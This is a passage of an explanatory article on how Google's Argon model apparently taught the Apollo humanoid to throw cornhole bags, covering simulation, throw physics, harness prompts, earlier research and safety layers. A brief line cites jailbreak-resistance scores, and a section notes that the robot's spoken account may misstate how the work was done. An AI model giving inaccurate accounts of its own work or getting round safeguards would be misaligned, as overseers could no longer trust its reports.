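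The 30-millisecond delay matters in a throw because an arm turning at 13 radians per second moves 22 degrees in that time. If the simulation omits the delay and the fingers open at the planned time, the bag leaves the hand while the arm is still 22 degrees behind its planned position. A throw planned to rise at 45 degrees then rises at about 23, and from the regulation distance it lands roughly 2 m short. If the fingers are also 30 milliseconds late, the two delays cancel and the bag lands as planned.

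A good match doesn't guarantee that the values are right. During a steady turn, a weakly controlled motor with no delay can trail its command by the same constant 0.06 radians as a motor with a 30-millisecond delay, and the recordings would look identical. They differ at the start of the movement, when the delayed motor stays still for 30 milliseconds and the weakly controlled one begins to move at once. Engineers therefore record movements that start, stop and change speed, preferably including some as fast as the task itself.

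The search for the best values can be slow when there are several unknowns. *Advancing Real2Sim2Real Transfer for Policy Training via Embodied World Modeling* (2025) compared its own method with simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes and gradually tightens the standard for keeping them. The new method improved the speed of the search by about 90% but cut the error in the estimated values by less than 4%, so simulated annealing had evidently come close to the same answer.

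Di Palo's post mentions system identification, but the quantities Argon adjusted and the recordings it used are not public. Delays in the arm and hand would be the natural quantities to adjust first. The board's friction would matter only if the bags slid into the hole.

### The test that began with one photograph

The seven throws don't show how much the simulation contributed, because nobody has reported how Apollo throws without one. A separate Google test did compare a robot's performance before and after training on simulated data. Antipov reports that Argon built a three-dimensional simulation of a table for robot arms from a single photograph, then drew up 77 tasks and generated more than 4,500 practice episodes. After training on these episodes, the real robot raised its success rate from 56% to 75% and cut its mean time per task from 35 to 24 seconds.

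Antipov does not give the number of real trials behind these internal figures. With 50 trials before the training and 50 after, the 19-point gain would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way. With 500 of each, the margin would be 6. The percentages could even come from a very small test, since 9 successes out of 16 before the training and 12 out of 16 after would give the same figures.

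The shorter time may also just reflect the higher success rate. If every success took 10 seconds and every failed attempt ran to a 67-second limit, the mean would fall from 35 seconds at a 56% success rate to 24 seconds at 75%, even though the robot was no faster. If Google averaged only the successful attempts, the robot did get faster, taking nearly a third less time. Antipov's wording allows both readings.

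A single photograph also doesn't establish how large the objects are or show their backs, weight or friction, so Argon must have estimated these. If the gain is real, the estimates were good enough for a robot arm moving objects on a table, where it can track an object and correct its movement along the way. The robot can't correct a throw after releasing the bag, so the simulated speed and timing have to be much more accurate.

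### Other automatic builders

Google was not the first to use a simulation to turn a video into a robot skill. In June 2026, four months before the cornhole demonstration, *Video2Sim2Real* (Han et al., 2026) presented a system for learning skilled hand movements from a single video of a person.

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, describes the most thoroughly documented builder of this kind, a program from NVIDIA and several universities that turns one ordinary video of a scene into a working simulation. The program picks a representative frame, estimates the depth of every pixel with an existing model, and uses the camera's calibration to turn the pixels into a cloud of points in space. A vision-language model lists the objects. The program then cuts out one object at a time, painting in the background behind it, until no objects are left. Another model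 generates a solid shape for each object, and the program fits that shape to the cloud of points. It breaks hollow shapes into simpler pieces for collisions, which deals with the problem of the filled-in hole. It then places everything in a physics program and pushes apart any objects that overlap.

This takes about five minutes per object. Ranawaka and colleagues scored the reconstructed shapes in 12 test scenes between 0.81 and 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. After a person spent three minutes adjusting each object, the scores rose to between 0.93 and 0.99. When a demonstration doesn't mention whether anyone touched up the result, similar human help may have improved it.

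SimFoundry gets plausible values for mass and friction from the vision-language model, rather than measuring them by moving the real robot, as system identification does. These values were good enough for its purpose, which was to predict how well different robot-control models would do on seven real tasks. The success rates in simulation had an average correlation of 0.911 with the real ones, where 1 means that the points lie exactly on a straight line. The correlation for an earlier system, PolaRiS, was more than 0.59 lower when neither system had any extra tuning. But a high correlation does not show that the simulated results match the real ones, since it would still be perfect if every model scored 20 points too high in simulation. A constant error matters more in throwing, because a simulated bag that always flew 20 cm too far would miss.

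Ranawaka and colleagues also trained robots on data from their simulations. Without practising in the real world, one robot put a pot on a stove in 99% of real trials and another stacked dishes in 100%. Storing a marker was harder, but success rose from 60% to 92% when the training mixed real and simulated data. Varying the simulated objects raised average success by 17%, varying the layouts by 21%, and varying the tasks by 40%. The abstract presents all three gains as real-world results, but the paper's breakdown for varied tasks comes from simulation.

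In a SimFoundry experiment that closely resembles Google's photograph test, the researchers reconstructed a cluttered scene, used the vision-language model to propose tasks, generated all the training examples in simulation and tested the result on a real robot. On 13 tasks from the training data, success rose from 28% to 46%, a gain of 18 points compared with Google's 19. On seven tasks left out of the training, it stayed at 26%, or reached 29% with a different starting model. So the robot improved almost only on tasks it had practised. Antipov does not mention whether Google's real trials used tasks from the list of 77. If they did, the 75% is probably weak evidence of how well the robot would do on new tasks. SimFoundry is limited to table-top scenes, so it could not have built a cornhole court as it stands.

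World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) followed a month later. World Labs, an American company that builds AI models of three-dimensional scenes, had just acquired the robotics start-up SceniX. It reported training robots purely in simulation to route cables, move test tubes and pick single pencils out of a pile, among other tasks. In five of the tasks, a real robot then worked for an hour without human intervention. The company also tested versions of a controller that passes a cube between two arms, running each through 2,000 simulated and 100 real trials. Versions that did better in simulation also did better in reality. World Labs described the combination of direct transfer from simulation to real robots and reliable prediction of real performance as a first, although Ranawaka and colleagues had reported both in June. It published its results as a company announcement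 with charts and videos, which makes them harder to examine than SimFoundry's.

World Labs' method for checking a simulation is the part of this work that would transfer best to cornhole. World Labs sends the same recorded commands to the simulated and the real robot, lets neither correct itself along the way, and compares the results. For a throw, that would mean running the same swing on the simulated and the real Apollo and measuring how far apart the two bags land. Google has not published this distance for Argon's simulation.

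## What is practised in simulation, and what only in real throws?

According to 何, Argon adjusted Apollo's posture and swing in simulation and adjusted the release point by a few centimetres in real throws. Antipov gives the usual reason for starting in a simulator: a robot can make mistakes there without damaging expensive hardware or wearing out its moving parts. Google has not disclosed how Argon searched for a better swing or how it worked out a correction from a miss. The physics of a throw, however, explains why the work would be split roughly this way between simulation and real throws.

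### The physics of one throw

The numbers here illustrate a simple case and do not describe Apollo's throw. Suppose the bag lands 8 m away, at the height at which it left the hand, and ignore the air for now. Its range is

*R* = *v*² sin(2*θ*) / *g*

where *θ* is the launch angle above the horizontal, and *v* and *g* are the release speed and the acceleration of gravity, as before. At 45 degrees the sine equals 1, and the bag needs a speed of 8.86 m/s.

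A throw 1% too fast goes 2% too far, or 16 cm here, about the width of the hole. This ratio is the same at every launch angle, so changing the angle doesn't make the throw less sensitive to an error in speed.

If the fingers open 10 milliseconds early or late, the bag lands short. A hand moving at 8.86 m/s on a 0.7 m arm turns about the shoulder at 12.7 radians (725 degrees) per second, and its direction of travel turns at the same rate. A 10-millisecond error therefore changes the launch angle by about 7 degrees, which shortens the throw by about 25 cm. It also shifts the release point 9 cm along the hand's arc. A late release starts the bag farther forward and higher, which makes up for some of the lost distance, so the bag lands 15 cm short. An early release starts it farther back and lower, so it lands 40 cm short.

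The effect of smaller timing errors depends heavily on the launch angle. The table compares three throws that would all travel 8 m if the hand opened on time. The last column gives the apparent front-to-back size, viewed along the bag's path, of a 15 cm hole in a board that slopes up at ten degrees.

| Launch angle | Speed needed | Hand opens 3 ms early | Hand opens 3 ms late | Apparent size of hole |
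|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35° | 9.14 m/s | 30 cm short | 25 cm long | 11 cm |
| 45° | 8.86 m/s | 6 cm short | 1 cm long | 12 cm |
| 55° | 9.14 m/s | 17 cm long | 22 cm short | 14 cm |

Timing errors matter least at a release angle of about 47 degrees, where letting go of the bag 3 milliseconds early or late changes where it lands by only about 2 cm. Argon could have found this angle by practising in a fairly crude simulation, because it follows from gravity and the length of the arm, which a physics program models well.

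MuJoCo's default time step is 2 milliseconds, and the simulated hand can open only at one step or the next. For the 35-degree throw, releasing the bag one step later moves its landing point by about 18 cm. A careful programmer would therefore shorten the steps around the release or calculate the exact release time between two steps.

### Searching over a few numbers

Engineers usually practise a movement in simulation either by searching over a few numbers that describe it or by reinforcement learning.

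A handful of numbers can describe a whole cornhole swing: how far back the arm goes, how fast it comes forward, how much the elbow bends, where the hand opens and which way the trunk faces. A program tries different values, simulates a throw with each set and gives it a score such as

*C* = *m*² + *λ J*

Here *m* is how far the bag lands from the centre of the hole, *J* measures how jerky the swing is, and *λ* sets how much smoothness counts. The program searches for the lowest *C*. The smooth arc in 何's report would be consistent with such a score. Smoothness also helps in practice because real motors follow gradual changes of speed more closely than sudden ones.

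Trying ten values for each of five numbers, in every combination, takes 100,000 simulated throws. A common alternative, the cross-entropy method, needs far fewer. The program picks 50 sets of values at random, simulates them all, keeps the ten best, and picks the next 50 from values close to those ten, so each round narrows the search. Twenty rounds take 1,000 throws, which is often enough for a smooth problem of this size.

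An exhaustive search works only if the list of numbers is short. If the SharpaWave hand threw the bags, trying ten settings for each of its 22 degrees of freedom would require testing 10²² combinations. An engineer would normally open all the fingers with a single command and search only over its timing.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a neural network called the policy controls the motors throughout the movement. Many times a second, it receives the angles and speeds of the joints and outputs the next commands. The training program scores each simulated attempt and adjusts the network to make commands that led to high scores more likely.

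This gives the robot much more freedom but also makes the problem larger. With 50 commands a second to each of seven arm joints, a one-second swing contains 350 numbers instead of five. The score depends mostly on where the bag lands, more than a second after the hand lets go, and the program has to work out from many attempts which of the 350 numbers affected it. Engineers shorten this work by starting from a human movement, so the swing in the video would have been useful here too.

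The approach is now common enough that even small robots use it. DeGeurin's *Microduck is a robot built to fall down—and learn new tricks* (2026) describes one the size of a lampshade, with a simulated twin that learns new skills by reinforcement learning. On a much larger scale, Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that the robotics company Skild AI trained its S1 system first on drills based on human movements, then through more than 140 years of simulated self-play, before it played soccer in the real world. At three seconds a throw, 140 years would be enough for about 1.5 billion cornhole throws. But cornhole has a stationary target, so it doesn't require the constant reactions to a moving ball and other players that soccer does.

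In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robots to follow the path of language models, with large-scale imitation first and reinforcement learning in simulators afterwards. Vedder thinks the remaining research is to make that second stage work in conventional simulators built from real scenes. The cornhole demonstration goes from a real scene to a simulator and back, but it would support the argument for reinforcement learning only if Argon had used that method, which a single throw at a fixed target doesn't require.

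Argon may also have done the searching itself, by running a throw, reading the result and editing the numbers in its own program. Rao's list of uses for Argon includes improving a robot's actions in simulation and repeated self-improvement on real hardware. The cornhole test followed the same sequence, but the list doesn't specify a method.

It seems most likely that the robot used a short list of adjustable numbers to control the throw, whoever or whatever adjusted them. The release point would be one of those numbers, so moving it a few centimetres would mean changing one value. A trained policy has no such setting unless someone builds it in. Reinforcement learning could still have helped keep the robot balanced. A 4 kg arm with its mass centred 0.3 m from the shoulder would carry almost four times the bag's momentum at release, and the body has to absorb the arm's momentum when the arm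 stops.

### The sim-to-real gap

A swing that sinks every bag in simulation can still miss on the real robot. Roboticists call this difference between simulated and real results the sim-to-real gap. According to Antipov, simulators do not always exactly reproduce things such as friction, object mass and sensor behaviour. For cornhole, several other causes matter at least as much.

The bag is soft, so its pellets shift away from the shoulder during the swing. Its centre of mass therefore follows a slightly wider arc than the palm and is moving faster at release. A simulation that models the bag as a rigid block fixed to the palm leaves out this effect.

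The fingers also rub against the cloth as they open. A 450 g bag at 8.86 m/s has about 17.7 joules of kinetic energy. If the fingers drag on the bag with a force of 10 newtons over its last 3 cm in the hand, it loses 0.3 joules, or 1.7% of that energy. Range on level ground is proportional to kinetic energy, so the throw is also 1.7% shorter.

There are also delays in the arm's motors and in the opening of the hand, which cancel out only if they are equally long.

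MuJoCo leaves out air resistance unless the programmer sets a density for the air, but air resistance affects a light, flat bag more than one might expect. The drag depends on how the bag is turned, because a bag that flies edge-on, like a frisbee, meets only a fifth as much air as one that flies face-on.

The next table shows what each omission would do to the 8 m throw at 45 degrees. The sizes are plausible assumptions, not measurements of Apollo.

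| Missing from the simulation | Assumed size | Where the real bag lands |
|---|---|---|
| Pellets slump outward | 1 cm | 23 cm long |
| Fingers drag on the cloth | 10 N over 3 cm | 14 cm short |
| Arm lags behind its command | 10 ms | 40 cm short |
| Hand opens late | 10 ms | 15 cm short |
| Air, bag edge-on | bag 3 cm thick | about 30 cm short |
| Air, bag face-on | bag 15 cm square | more than 1 m short |

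Almost any of these is enough to make the bag miss the hole. System identification can make the simulated motors behave much like the real ones, but it is harder to apply to the bag because the robot has no sensor for where the pellets are.

### Domain randomisation

The common remedy for a gap of this kind is domain randomisation, which means varying the simulation's uncertain quantities during practice. Instead of assuming that the hand takes 50 milliseconds to open, a program might draw a new delay between 40 and 60 for every throw, along with a new bag weight, a new friction value and a new motor lag. It then looks for the swing that does best on average over all these versions:

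minimise over *a*: the average over *φ* of *m*(*a*, *φ*)²

where *a* is the list of numbers that describe the swing, *φ* is one random version of the simulation, and *m* is again the distance by which the bag misses. If the real robot resembles some of the versions, a swing that works in nearly all of them will probably work on it too.

Varying the simulation can help with part of learning to throw. Suppose the timing of the release is uncertain by 3 milliseconds either way. In one fixed simulation, launches at 35 and 47 degrees both put the bag in the hole every time, so practice doesn't favour either angle. When the simulated timing varies, the 35-degree throw misses by up to 30 cm and the 47-degree throw by up to about 2 cm, so the program settles near 47 degrees.

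Randomisation can't do the same for speed. If the real arm may be 2% faster or slower than the simulated one, the bag may land 32 cm long or short, and according to the range formula, no angle reduces this error. The swing that does best on average is therefore one aimed at the middle of the possibilities.

Domain randomisation helps a walking robot more than a throwing one. If the floor is more slippery than expected, the walking robot's sensors register the slip, and a policy that has practised on slippery floors can respond at the next step. A throwing robot has no next step in which to correct the throw. In Rao's Spot example, by contrast, the instructions have two checking agents confirm that the gripper is correctly placed over the bin before it lets go of the can. Apollo could check its aim before a throw, but not how fast the bag would leave its hand.

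Neither Antipov nor 何 mentions domain randomisation, and Argon may not have used it. A robot that can make a few real throws needs it less.

### Why a few real throws can be enough

Suppose the first real bag lands 24 cm short. The formula for the range also gives the effect of a small change in speed:

Δ*R* ≈ (2*R* / *v*) Δ*v*

For the 8 m throw, 2*R* / *v* is 1.81, so each extra 0.1 m/s carries the bag about 18 cm farther. In the model, the bag needs 0.13 m/s more speed to gain 24 cm.

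The bag landed 24 cm short, so the model is slightly wrong. If the real throw responds only 80% as strongly as the model predicts, the first correction adds 19 cm and leaves the bag about 5 cm short. A second correction leaves it about 1 cm short. In general, if *k* is the real response divided by the predicted one, each correction multiplies the remaining error by (1 − *k*). If *k* is 0.5, the error halves each time, from 24 cm to 12, 6 and 3. If *k* is 1.5, the error also halves, but the bag lands alternately long and short. The corrections fail to settle only if the real response is at least twice the predicted one or goes the wrong way.

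A simulation can be accurate enough to guide corrections even if it is too inaccurate to sink a bag. Leaving out air resistance, for example, puts the edge-on bag about 30 cm off target but changes the effect of extra speed by only about 7%. A correction calculated without air resistance would therefore remove all but about 2 cm of the miss.

The correction also doesn't depend on the cause of the miss. Slumped pellets, a slow motor and a board that the cameras placed too near would each require the same change in speed if they produced the same 24 cm miss. The robot corrects sideways misses in the same way by turning its trunk, and one degree moves the landing point by 14 cm at 8 m. TossingBot, an earlier Google robot arm that threw objects into bins, used a related method and learned corrections to a simple ballistic formula.

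According to 何, Argon corrected the release point, not the speed. If the hand moves at a steady speed and releases the bag near 45 degrees, moving the release point by 3 cm hardly changes where the bag lands, and no shift would recover 24 cm. At 35 degrees, letting go about 2.6 cm later on the arc would recover it. The arm may instead have still been speeding up. If it accelerated evenly from rest to full speed over 0.3 seconds, letting go 3 cm later would add about 1% to the speed, which would add 18 cm to the throw even at 45 degrees. Either explanation would fit a correction of a few centimetres, as would a smaller miss or a looser use of "release point" in 何's report.

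Argon could work out such a change slowly between throws, but carrying it out required software and motors that respond much faster than a large language model.

Other researchers have used real failures without a physics simulator. In *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained models on videos of people to predict how an action will change a scene and how close the scene is to success. When a robot got into difficulty, these models proposed and ranked actions that might rescue the attempt, and the robot's controller then learned from the rescues. Across seven real tasks, success rose from 40% to 81% without human intervention. Their method relies on failures that the robot can still recover from. A throw that has missed the board can't be rescued, but where the bag lands shows how far and in which direction to correct the next throw.

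### What correction cannot remove

No robot repeats a throw exactly. The bag sits a little differently between the fingers each time, the pellets shift, and the delay in opening the hand varies. Twenty throws with identical commands would land in a cluster. A steady error shifts the centre of the cluster away from the hole, and changing the commands can move it back. Random scatter determines the width of the cluster, which stays the same wherever the centre is.

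If the robot corrects in full after every throw, the scatter gets worse, because each correction includes the previous throw's random error. For example, if single throws typically land 10 cm from the centre of the cluster, the typical miss grows to 14 cm. If the robot instead averages four throws and then corrects once, the typical miss is about 11 cm. Correcting half of each miss gives about 12 cm in the long run, but takes longer to get rid of a large steady error.

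To reduce the scatter itself, an engineer has to change the throw or the machine. It would help to place the bag in the hand the same way every time, make the hand open more consistently, or choose a launch angle at which timing matters less. To keep the scatter from speed alone to about 5 cm over 8 m, the hand has to repeat its speed to within about 0.3%.

Adjusting after each throw, as 何 describes, would therefore help while the steady error was larger than the scatter, and do slight harm after that. 何 doesn't mention whether Argon kept adjusting during the run of seven or stopped once the bags were going in.

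## What did Argon do itself, and what was already in place?

Argon probably worked much as an engineer would, writing and tuning a program that faster software carried out. A language model that answers in text can't keep a humanoid upright or time its fingers to the millisecond. Argon also corrected the throw after seeing real bags land, so the video was not its only source of information. Two short descriptions in circulation omit most of this work: that Apollo learned to throw "just by watching a video", and that Argon "zero-shotted" the task.

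The video is an example of the task, so "one-shot" would be more accurate than "zero-shot". Roboticists also use "zero-shot" for a skill that transfers from simulation to the real robot without any practice there. Di Palo mentions a few real throws before the streak, so that sense doesn't apply either. The word does fit in a narrower sense if nobody trained Argon specifically for cornhole. In that case, the model stayed the same throughout, and only the program it had written changed.

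The table separates what Google or the press reports have disclosed from what is only likely or unknown.

| Ingredient | What it supplied | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One video of a person | The rough shape of the swing | Disclosed |
| Argon's earlier training | The ability to interpret images, write code and reason about physics | Disclosed in outline; any training on robot data or cornhole is unknown |
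| Practice in simulation | A smooth swing within the robot's limits | Disclosed; the number of simulated throws is unknown |
| Real throws before the run | Misses to correct | Disclosed as "a few"; the exact number is unknown |
| Motor and balance software | Joint movements and a steady body | Likely |
| Harness | Images and measurements for Argon, and a way to send commands back | Likely; its contents are unknown |
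| A Gemini Robotics model | Perhaps picking up the bags | Unknown |
| Written prompts | The goal, and perhaps advice on reaching it | Likely; the wording is unknown |
| People at the site | Setting up the board, returning the bags, watching over the robot | Likely; the extent is unknown |

It is hard to tell how much the video added. Argon's training text almost certainly included descriptions of cornhole, and an underhand swing is simple enough for a program to find by trial and error in simulation. The video may have been essential, or it may only have saved time and made the swing look human. Giving Argon the same task in words alone would show how much the video helped, but neither Antipov nor 何 reports such a test.

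The earlier training is equally unclear. eWeek's *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’* also reports that recordings from Apollo 2 help to improve Gemini Robotics, but whether any of them were used to train Argon is not public.

### What a harness supplies

Google has not published the prompt for the cornhole test, but Rao published prompts for other robots. The most detailed is for the simple arm that stands a fallen mug upright and puts a napkin in it. Argon receives the task, a file describing the arm's current state, and a picture from the wrist camera with measurements drawn on it. A grid marks the table every 2 cm, with the coordinates in yellow. A cross shows where the gripper's jaws will meet, brackets show how far apart they are, and a green line shows which way the object is pointing. Argon can therefore read positions and angles from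 these markings instead of estimating them from an unmarked picture.

A run that follows the prompt goes roughly like this:

1. Argon decides how carefully to work. The prompt suggests two to four commands for a coarse attempt, four to seven if Argon wants to check its aim from just above the object, and eight to twenty for fine adjustments.
2. It sends a command to look at the mug and gets back a fresh picture with the grid drawn on it.
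3. It writes one sentence about what it observes, followed by a command to grasp. The command contains the mug's position on the table, the height of the grasp and the angles at which the jaws should approach.
4. The harness works out a path for the arm, drives the motors, closes the jaws and reports the result. If the grasp fails, Argon has instructions to look again and retry.
5. Argon sends commands that tilt the mug upright and lower it until it touches the table. It then does the same job with the napkin, using the mug as the target.

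The ability to detect contact was also already in place. The command for lowering an object has a setting called "max_lag" with a value of 0.012, which probably means that the arm stops when something in the way makes it trail its commanded position by 12 mm.

Argon recognises that the mug is lying down, works out that it has to stand before the napkin can go in, and chooses the numbers, while the harness does the measuring and moving. Argon's part is real problem-solving, and nobody programmed the sequence for this mug and napkin.

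None of the commands in the prompt is for throwing. The sample commands use speeds from 0.03 to 0.10, presumably in metres per second, and a regulation cornhole throw is about 90 times as fast as the highest of them, so Apollo needed another way to throw. An engineer could have added a throwing command with a few settings, such as swing speed and release point, and left Argon to choose the values. Or Argon could have written the whole swing as a list of joint angles and times, and sent it to the robot's motor software. The second would be a much greater achievement, but a correction of a few centimetres to the release point is consistent with both.

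Di Palo's mention of system identification is slight evidence for the second possibility. Matching a simulated arm to a real one requires recordings of how the real joints moved, and the mug harness's listed outputs don't include them. Either the cornhole harness gave Argon more detailed access to the robot, or a person supplied the recordings.

Rao's example with Spot, the four-legged robot that throws away soda cans, shows how much a prompt can contribute. The person who wrote it told Argon that one can was behind the robot and the other on a black table to the left, and which prepared skill to use for moving about and handling objects. (A skill, in this sense, is usually a package of instructions and scripts that a model can load when it needs them.) They also told Argon to use the front right foot for the pedal, and to have one checking agent confirm the foot's position and another the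 hand's. Argon built the simulated bin and practised balancing on three legs, which gave Spot a new movement, but the robot could already walk and pick up cans.

An older project with the same type of robot shows the human work behind such tools. At a 2025 hackathon, engineers at Boston Dynamics connected Spot to Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, an earlier Google model for reasoning about physical scenes. They gave it a short list of actions: go to a place, take a picture, identify an object, grasp it and put it down. One-line descriptions didn't work well enough, so the engineers kept rewriting them, adding, for instance, that Spot's front cameras are too low to show what is on a raised surface. Small changes in wording noticeably improved the results. The engineers compared the model to a person driving Spot with its tablet controller, who points at an object and leaves the details of the grasp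 to the robot.

If the cornhole prompt contained advice of this kind, Argon may have had much less to work out on its own. Even a short instruction such as "Swing underhand and let go at about 45 degrees" removes most of the bad throws from the search.

### Did a Gemini Robotics model run underneath?

A vision-language-action model outputs motor commands many times a second, and its skill is stored in a network trained on recordings of robots at work. Argon outputs text, including programs. Argon is far too slow to steer a moving arm, but the program it writes can be run again unchanged or with one number changed.

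Google often uses a reasoning model together with a vision-language-action model. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe a reasoning model that plans a task, tracks its progress and hands the movements to a vision-language-action model, which a developer declares as a tool. In a Mercedes-Benz trial with Apollo 2, the reasoning model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the hands and arms, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). Argon could have filled the planning role in the cornhole test. The people for such a setup were also available, since Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, credits both Di Palo and Rao.

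For the throw, though, such a model would have been an odd choice. Parada concedes that Google's robots still need to move faster, and The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* calls them slow and clumsy at the most fiddly tasks. The timing would also have been coarse, at least in the first generation. *Gemini Robotics* describes a reasoning model that updated its plan every 250 milliseconds and an action model that sent a motor command every 20 milliseconds. A hand moving at 9.1 m/s travels 18 cm between commands. Between commands, other software would have had to fill in the movement and open the fingers at the right moment.

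A fixed swing with a few adjustable numbers suits throwing better than a vision-language-action model does. The main advantage of such a model is that it reacts to what it sees during a movement, which helps when a mug slips. A throwing swing takes a fraction of a second, which leaves little time to react.

A Gemini Robotics model may have picked up each bag before Argon's program threw it. A soft bag lies differently every time, and these models are designed to grasp such objects. It is equally possible that a person put the bags in Apollo's hand, which would also have made the grip more consistent.

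Something also had to keep the robot from tipping. Suppose the 4 kg arm from the earlier example, with its mass centred 0.3 m from the shoulder, swings at 13 radians per second. If the body stops it in a fifth of a second, the shoulder takes an average forward push of about 80 newtons. At a shoulder height of 1.4 m, that push is roughly enough to start lifting the heels of a 73 kg robot (the weight The Decoder gives for the earlier Apollo) if its toes reach 15 cm in front of its centre of mass. A robot on legs would have to lean back or bend its knees as the arm comes through, and adjust within milliseconds.

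Parada says Gemini Robotics 2.5 can dynamically balance a robot's centre of gravity. But humanoid makers normally supply their own balance software, and on a wheeled Apollo the base would provide much of the stability. Argon's program most likely ran on top of either Gemini Robotics 2.5 or the maker's software.

Google has also combined the two kinds of model more loosely. According to EconoTimes, Google described Argon as a simulation engine that helped speed up the development of Gemini Robotics 2.5. In that role, Argon runs before the robot moves.

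### Earlier models that wrote robot programs

The idea of having a language model write a robot's program is several years old. In *Code as Policies* (2022), Jacky Liang and colleagues at Google gave a language model a few examples of instructions paired with short Python programs. The model then wrote programs for new instructions by combining ready-made functions for finding objects and moving the arm. It could add loops, conditions and arithmetic, for example to calculate evenly spaced points for the instruction "put the blocks in a line". The robot could do only what the functions allowed. Rao's list of commands for the mug is headed "Code-as-Policies Primitives", and Liang is among those credited for Gemini Robotics 2.

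*Eureka* (2023), by Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues at NVIDIA and several universities, used the language model GPT-4 to write reward functions, the short programs that score a simulated robot's attempts during reinforcement learning. Eureka trained a controller with each version, gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and asked for a better version. The resulting rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, and a simulated hand learned to spin a pen. The controllers ran only in simulation. A sequel, *DrEureka* (2024), also had the language model choose how much to vary the simulation's physical properties, and a real four-legged robot trained this way balanced on a yoga ball.

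In both Eureka papers, people supplied the simulator and the model of the robot. Antipov reports that Argon wrote the simulation code itself, which is the clearest advance over this older work, even if Argon started from an existing model of Apollo's body. Argon also took part in the steps before and after the simulation, from the video to the corrections on the real robot. Language models had done most of these jobs separately before 2026, but here one general-purpose model apparently did all of them for a single task. How new that is depends on how much people did to connect the steps.

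### What a score of 87% on ERQA measures

Google released ERQA (Embodied Reasoning Question Answering) in March 2025 with its first Gemini Robotics models. It has 400 multiple-choice questions, each about one or more pictures, many of them showing robots at work. In one question, a line drawn over the picture shows the path that a robot's gripper will follow, and the model has to choose what will happen. In others, it has to decide where an object is relative to another, whether a step of a task is finished, or which points match in two pictures taken from different places.

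When the test came out, the best models got about half the questions right. Less than two years later, Argon scored 87% on 400 questions, a result that chance could shift by about three points either way. This large improvement makes it more believable that Argon could follow a person's swing in a video, recognise the board and tell from a picture whether a bag had fallen short.

ERQA's questions are multiple choice, so a model can get full marks without ever estimating a speed. A cornhole throw from the regulation distance can miss if the speed is wrong by one per cent. *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) defines embodied reasoning as the ability to "comprehend and react to the world around us", and ERQA tests only the comprehension part.

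Hansen and Xu tested how accurately Gemini Robotics ER 2 could find the moment of a key event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. That is accurate enough for pouring coffee, but it is most of a cornhole bag's flight time and hundreds of times the timing error that matters at release. Argon is a different model and may do better. Google built ER 2 on Gemini 3.5 Flash and added training data for embodied reasoning, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026).

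In another respect, the score may understate Argon's ability. Rao writes that it reached 87% by "pure reasoning", which presumably means without running any programs. In the cornhole test, Argon could write a program to measure or calculate whatever it couldn't judge by eye, and Google promotes it mainly for its programming ability.

### The robot's own account

The robot's spoken account and the four-step description that 何 attributes to Argon are weak evidence of how the work was divided.

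An agent like Argon normally has a running record of its session: the prompt, the programs it wrote, the commands it sent and the results that came back. An account based on that record can be accurate about those things. For example, if Argon said it had moved the release point by 3 cm after the second throw, it could have taken that number from its own program. The record would probably not show that an engineer had repaired a calibration the day before, tried four other videos first or picked up the bags, unless somebody typed it in.

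Argon has no comparable record of how it interpreted the video. A statement such as "I tracked the elbow" could describe a program Argon ran or be a plausible guess about what happened inside the network.

Google also designs for spoken explanation. Parada lists explaining an approach while carrying it out as a feature of Gemini Robotics, useful for giving robots instructions. The robot's gestures and speech in the cornhole video may have come from the same kind of request, made for an audience. The session's record would be far better evidence than the speech, because it would contain the prompt, the code and every throw in order.

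### Safety when a model writes the movement

A throw is one of the more dangerous things a humanoid can do with its arm. At full speed, the 4 kg arm in the example above has at least 30 joules of kinetic energy, not counting whatever the hand is holding. ISO 10218, the usual safety standard for industrial robots, limits a robot to 25 cm per second while a person nearby guides it with hand controls. The hand in a regulation cornhole throw moves about 36 times as fast.

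Google's general policy is to use several layers of protection because it assumes each one is imperfect. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, written for the older Gemini Robotics 1.5, lists three: semantic, physical and operational. Roughly, the semantic layer covers whether the model recognises a dangerous action, the physical layer covers what the machine's own limits prevent, and the operational layer covers how people run it. The models are supposed to stop work when a person enters the robot's area, but Google says this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system" and that users are responsible for safe use. Google also rules out safety-critical work in its model card for ER 2.

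The newer models have more safety checks. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed once the area was clear. Parada introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, a test that measures, among other things, whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe requests to move and asks for human help when unsure. EconoTimes puts Argon's resistance to jailbreaks (instructions worded to get round a model's safeguards) at 99.5%, compared with 82% for ER 2.

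Little of this addresses the most likely danger in the cornhole test, which is an accidental programming error. A wrong sign in one line could swing the arm backwards at full speed even if no one asked for anything harmful. A monitor that stops the arm for people helps only if it reacts in time. If the forward swing takes 0.3 seconds and the monitor needs half a second to react, it can't interrupt the swing, so the area has to be clear before the arm starts.

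Engineers normally rely on safeguards outside the AI model to deal with such mistakes. The motor software blocks commands beyond fixed limits on speed, torque and joint angle, whoever wrote them, and a person stands by with an emergency stop. Engineers also test a new movement in simulation and then slowly on the machine. A slow rehearsal would show whether Apollo's arm hits its leg, but not whether the robot keeps its balance at full speed, because at a tenth of the speed the forces from the swing are only a hundredth as large.

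Google has not disclosed which of these precautions it took with Apollo. Neither Antipov nor 何 says whether the arm had limits, whether a person checked Argon's code before it ran, or how far people stood from the robot while it threw.

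## How does it compare with earlier robots that threw objects or learned from video?

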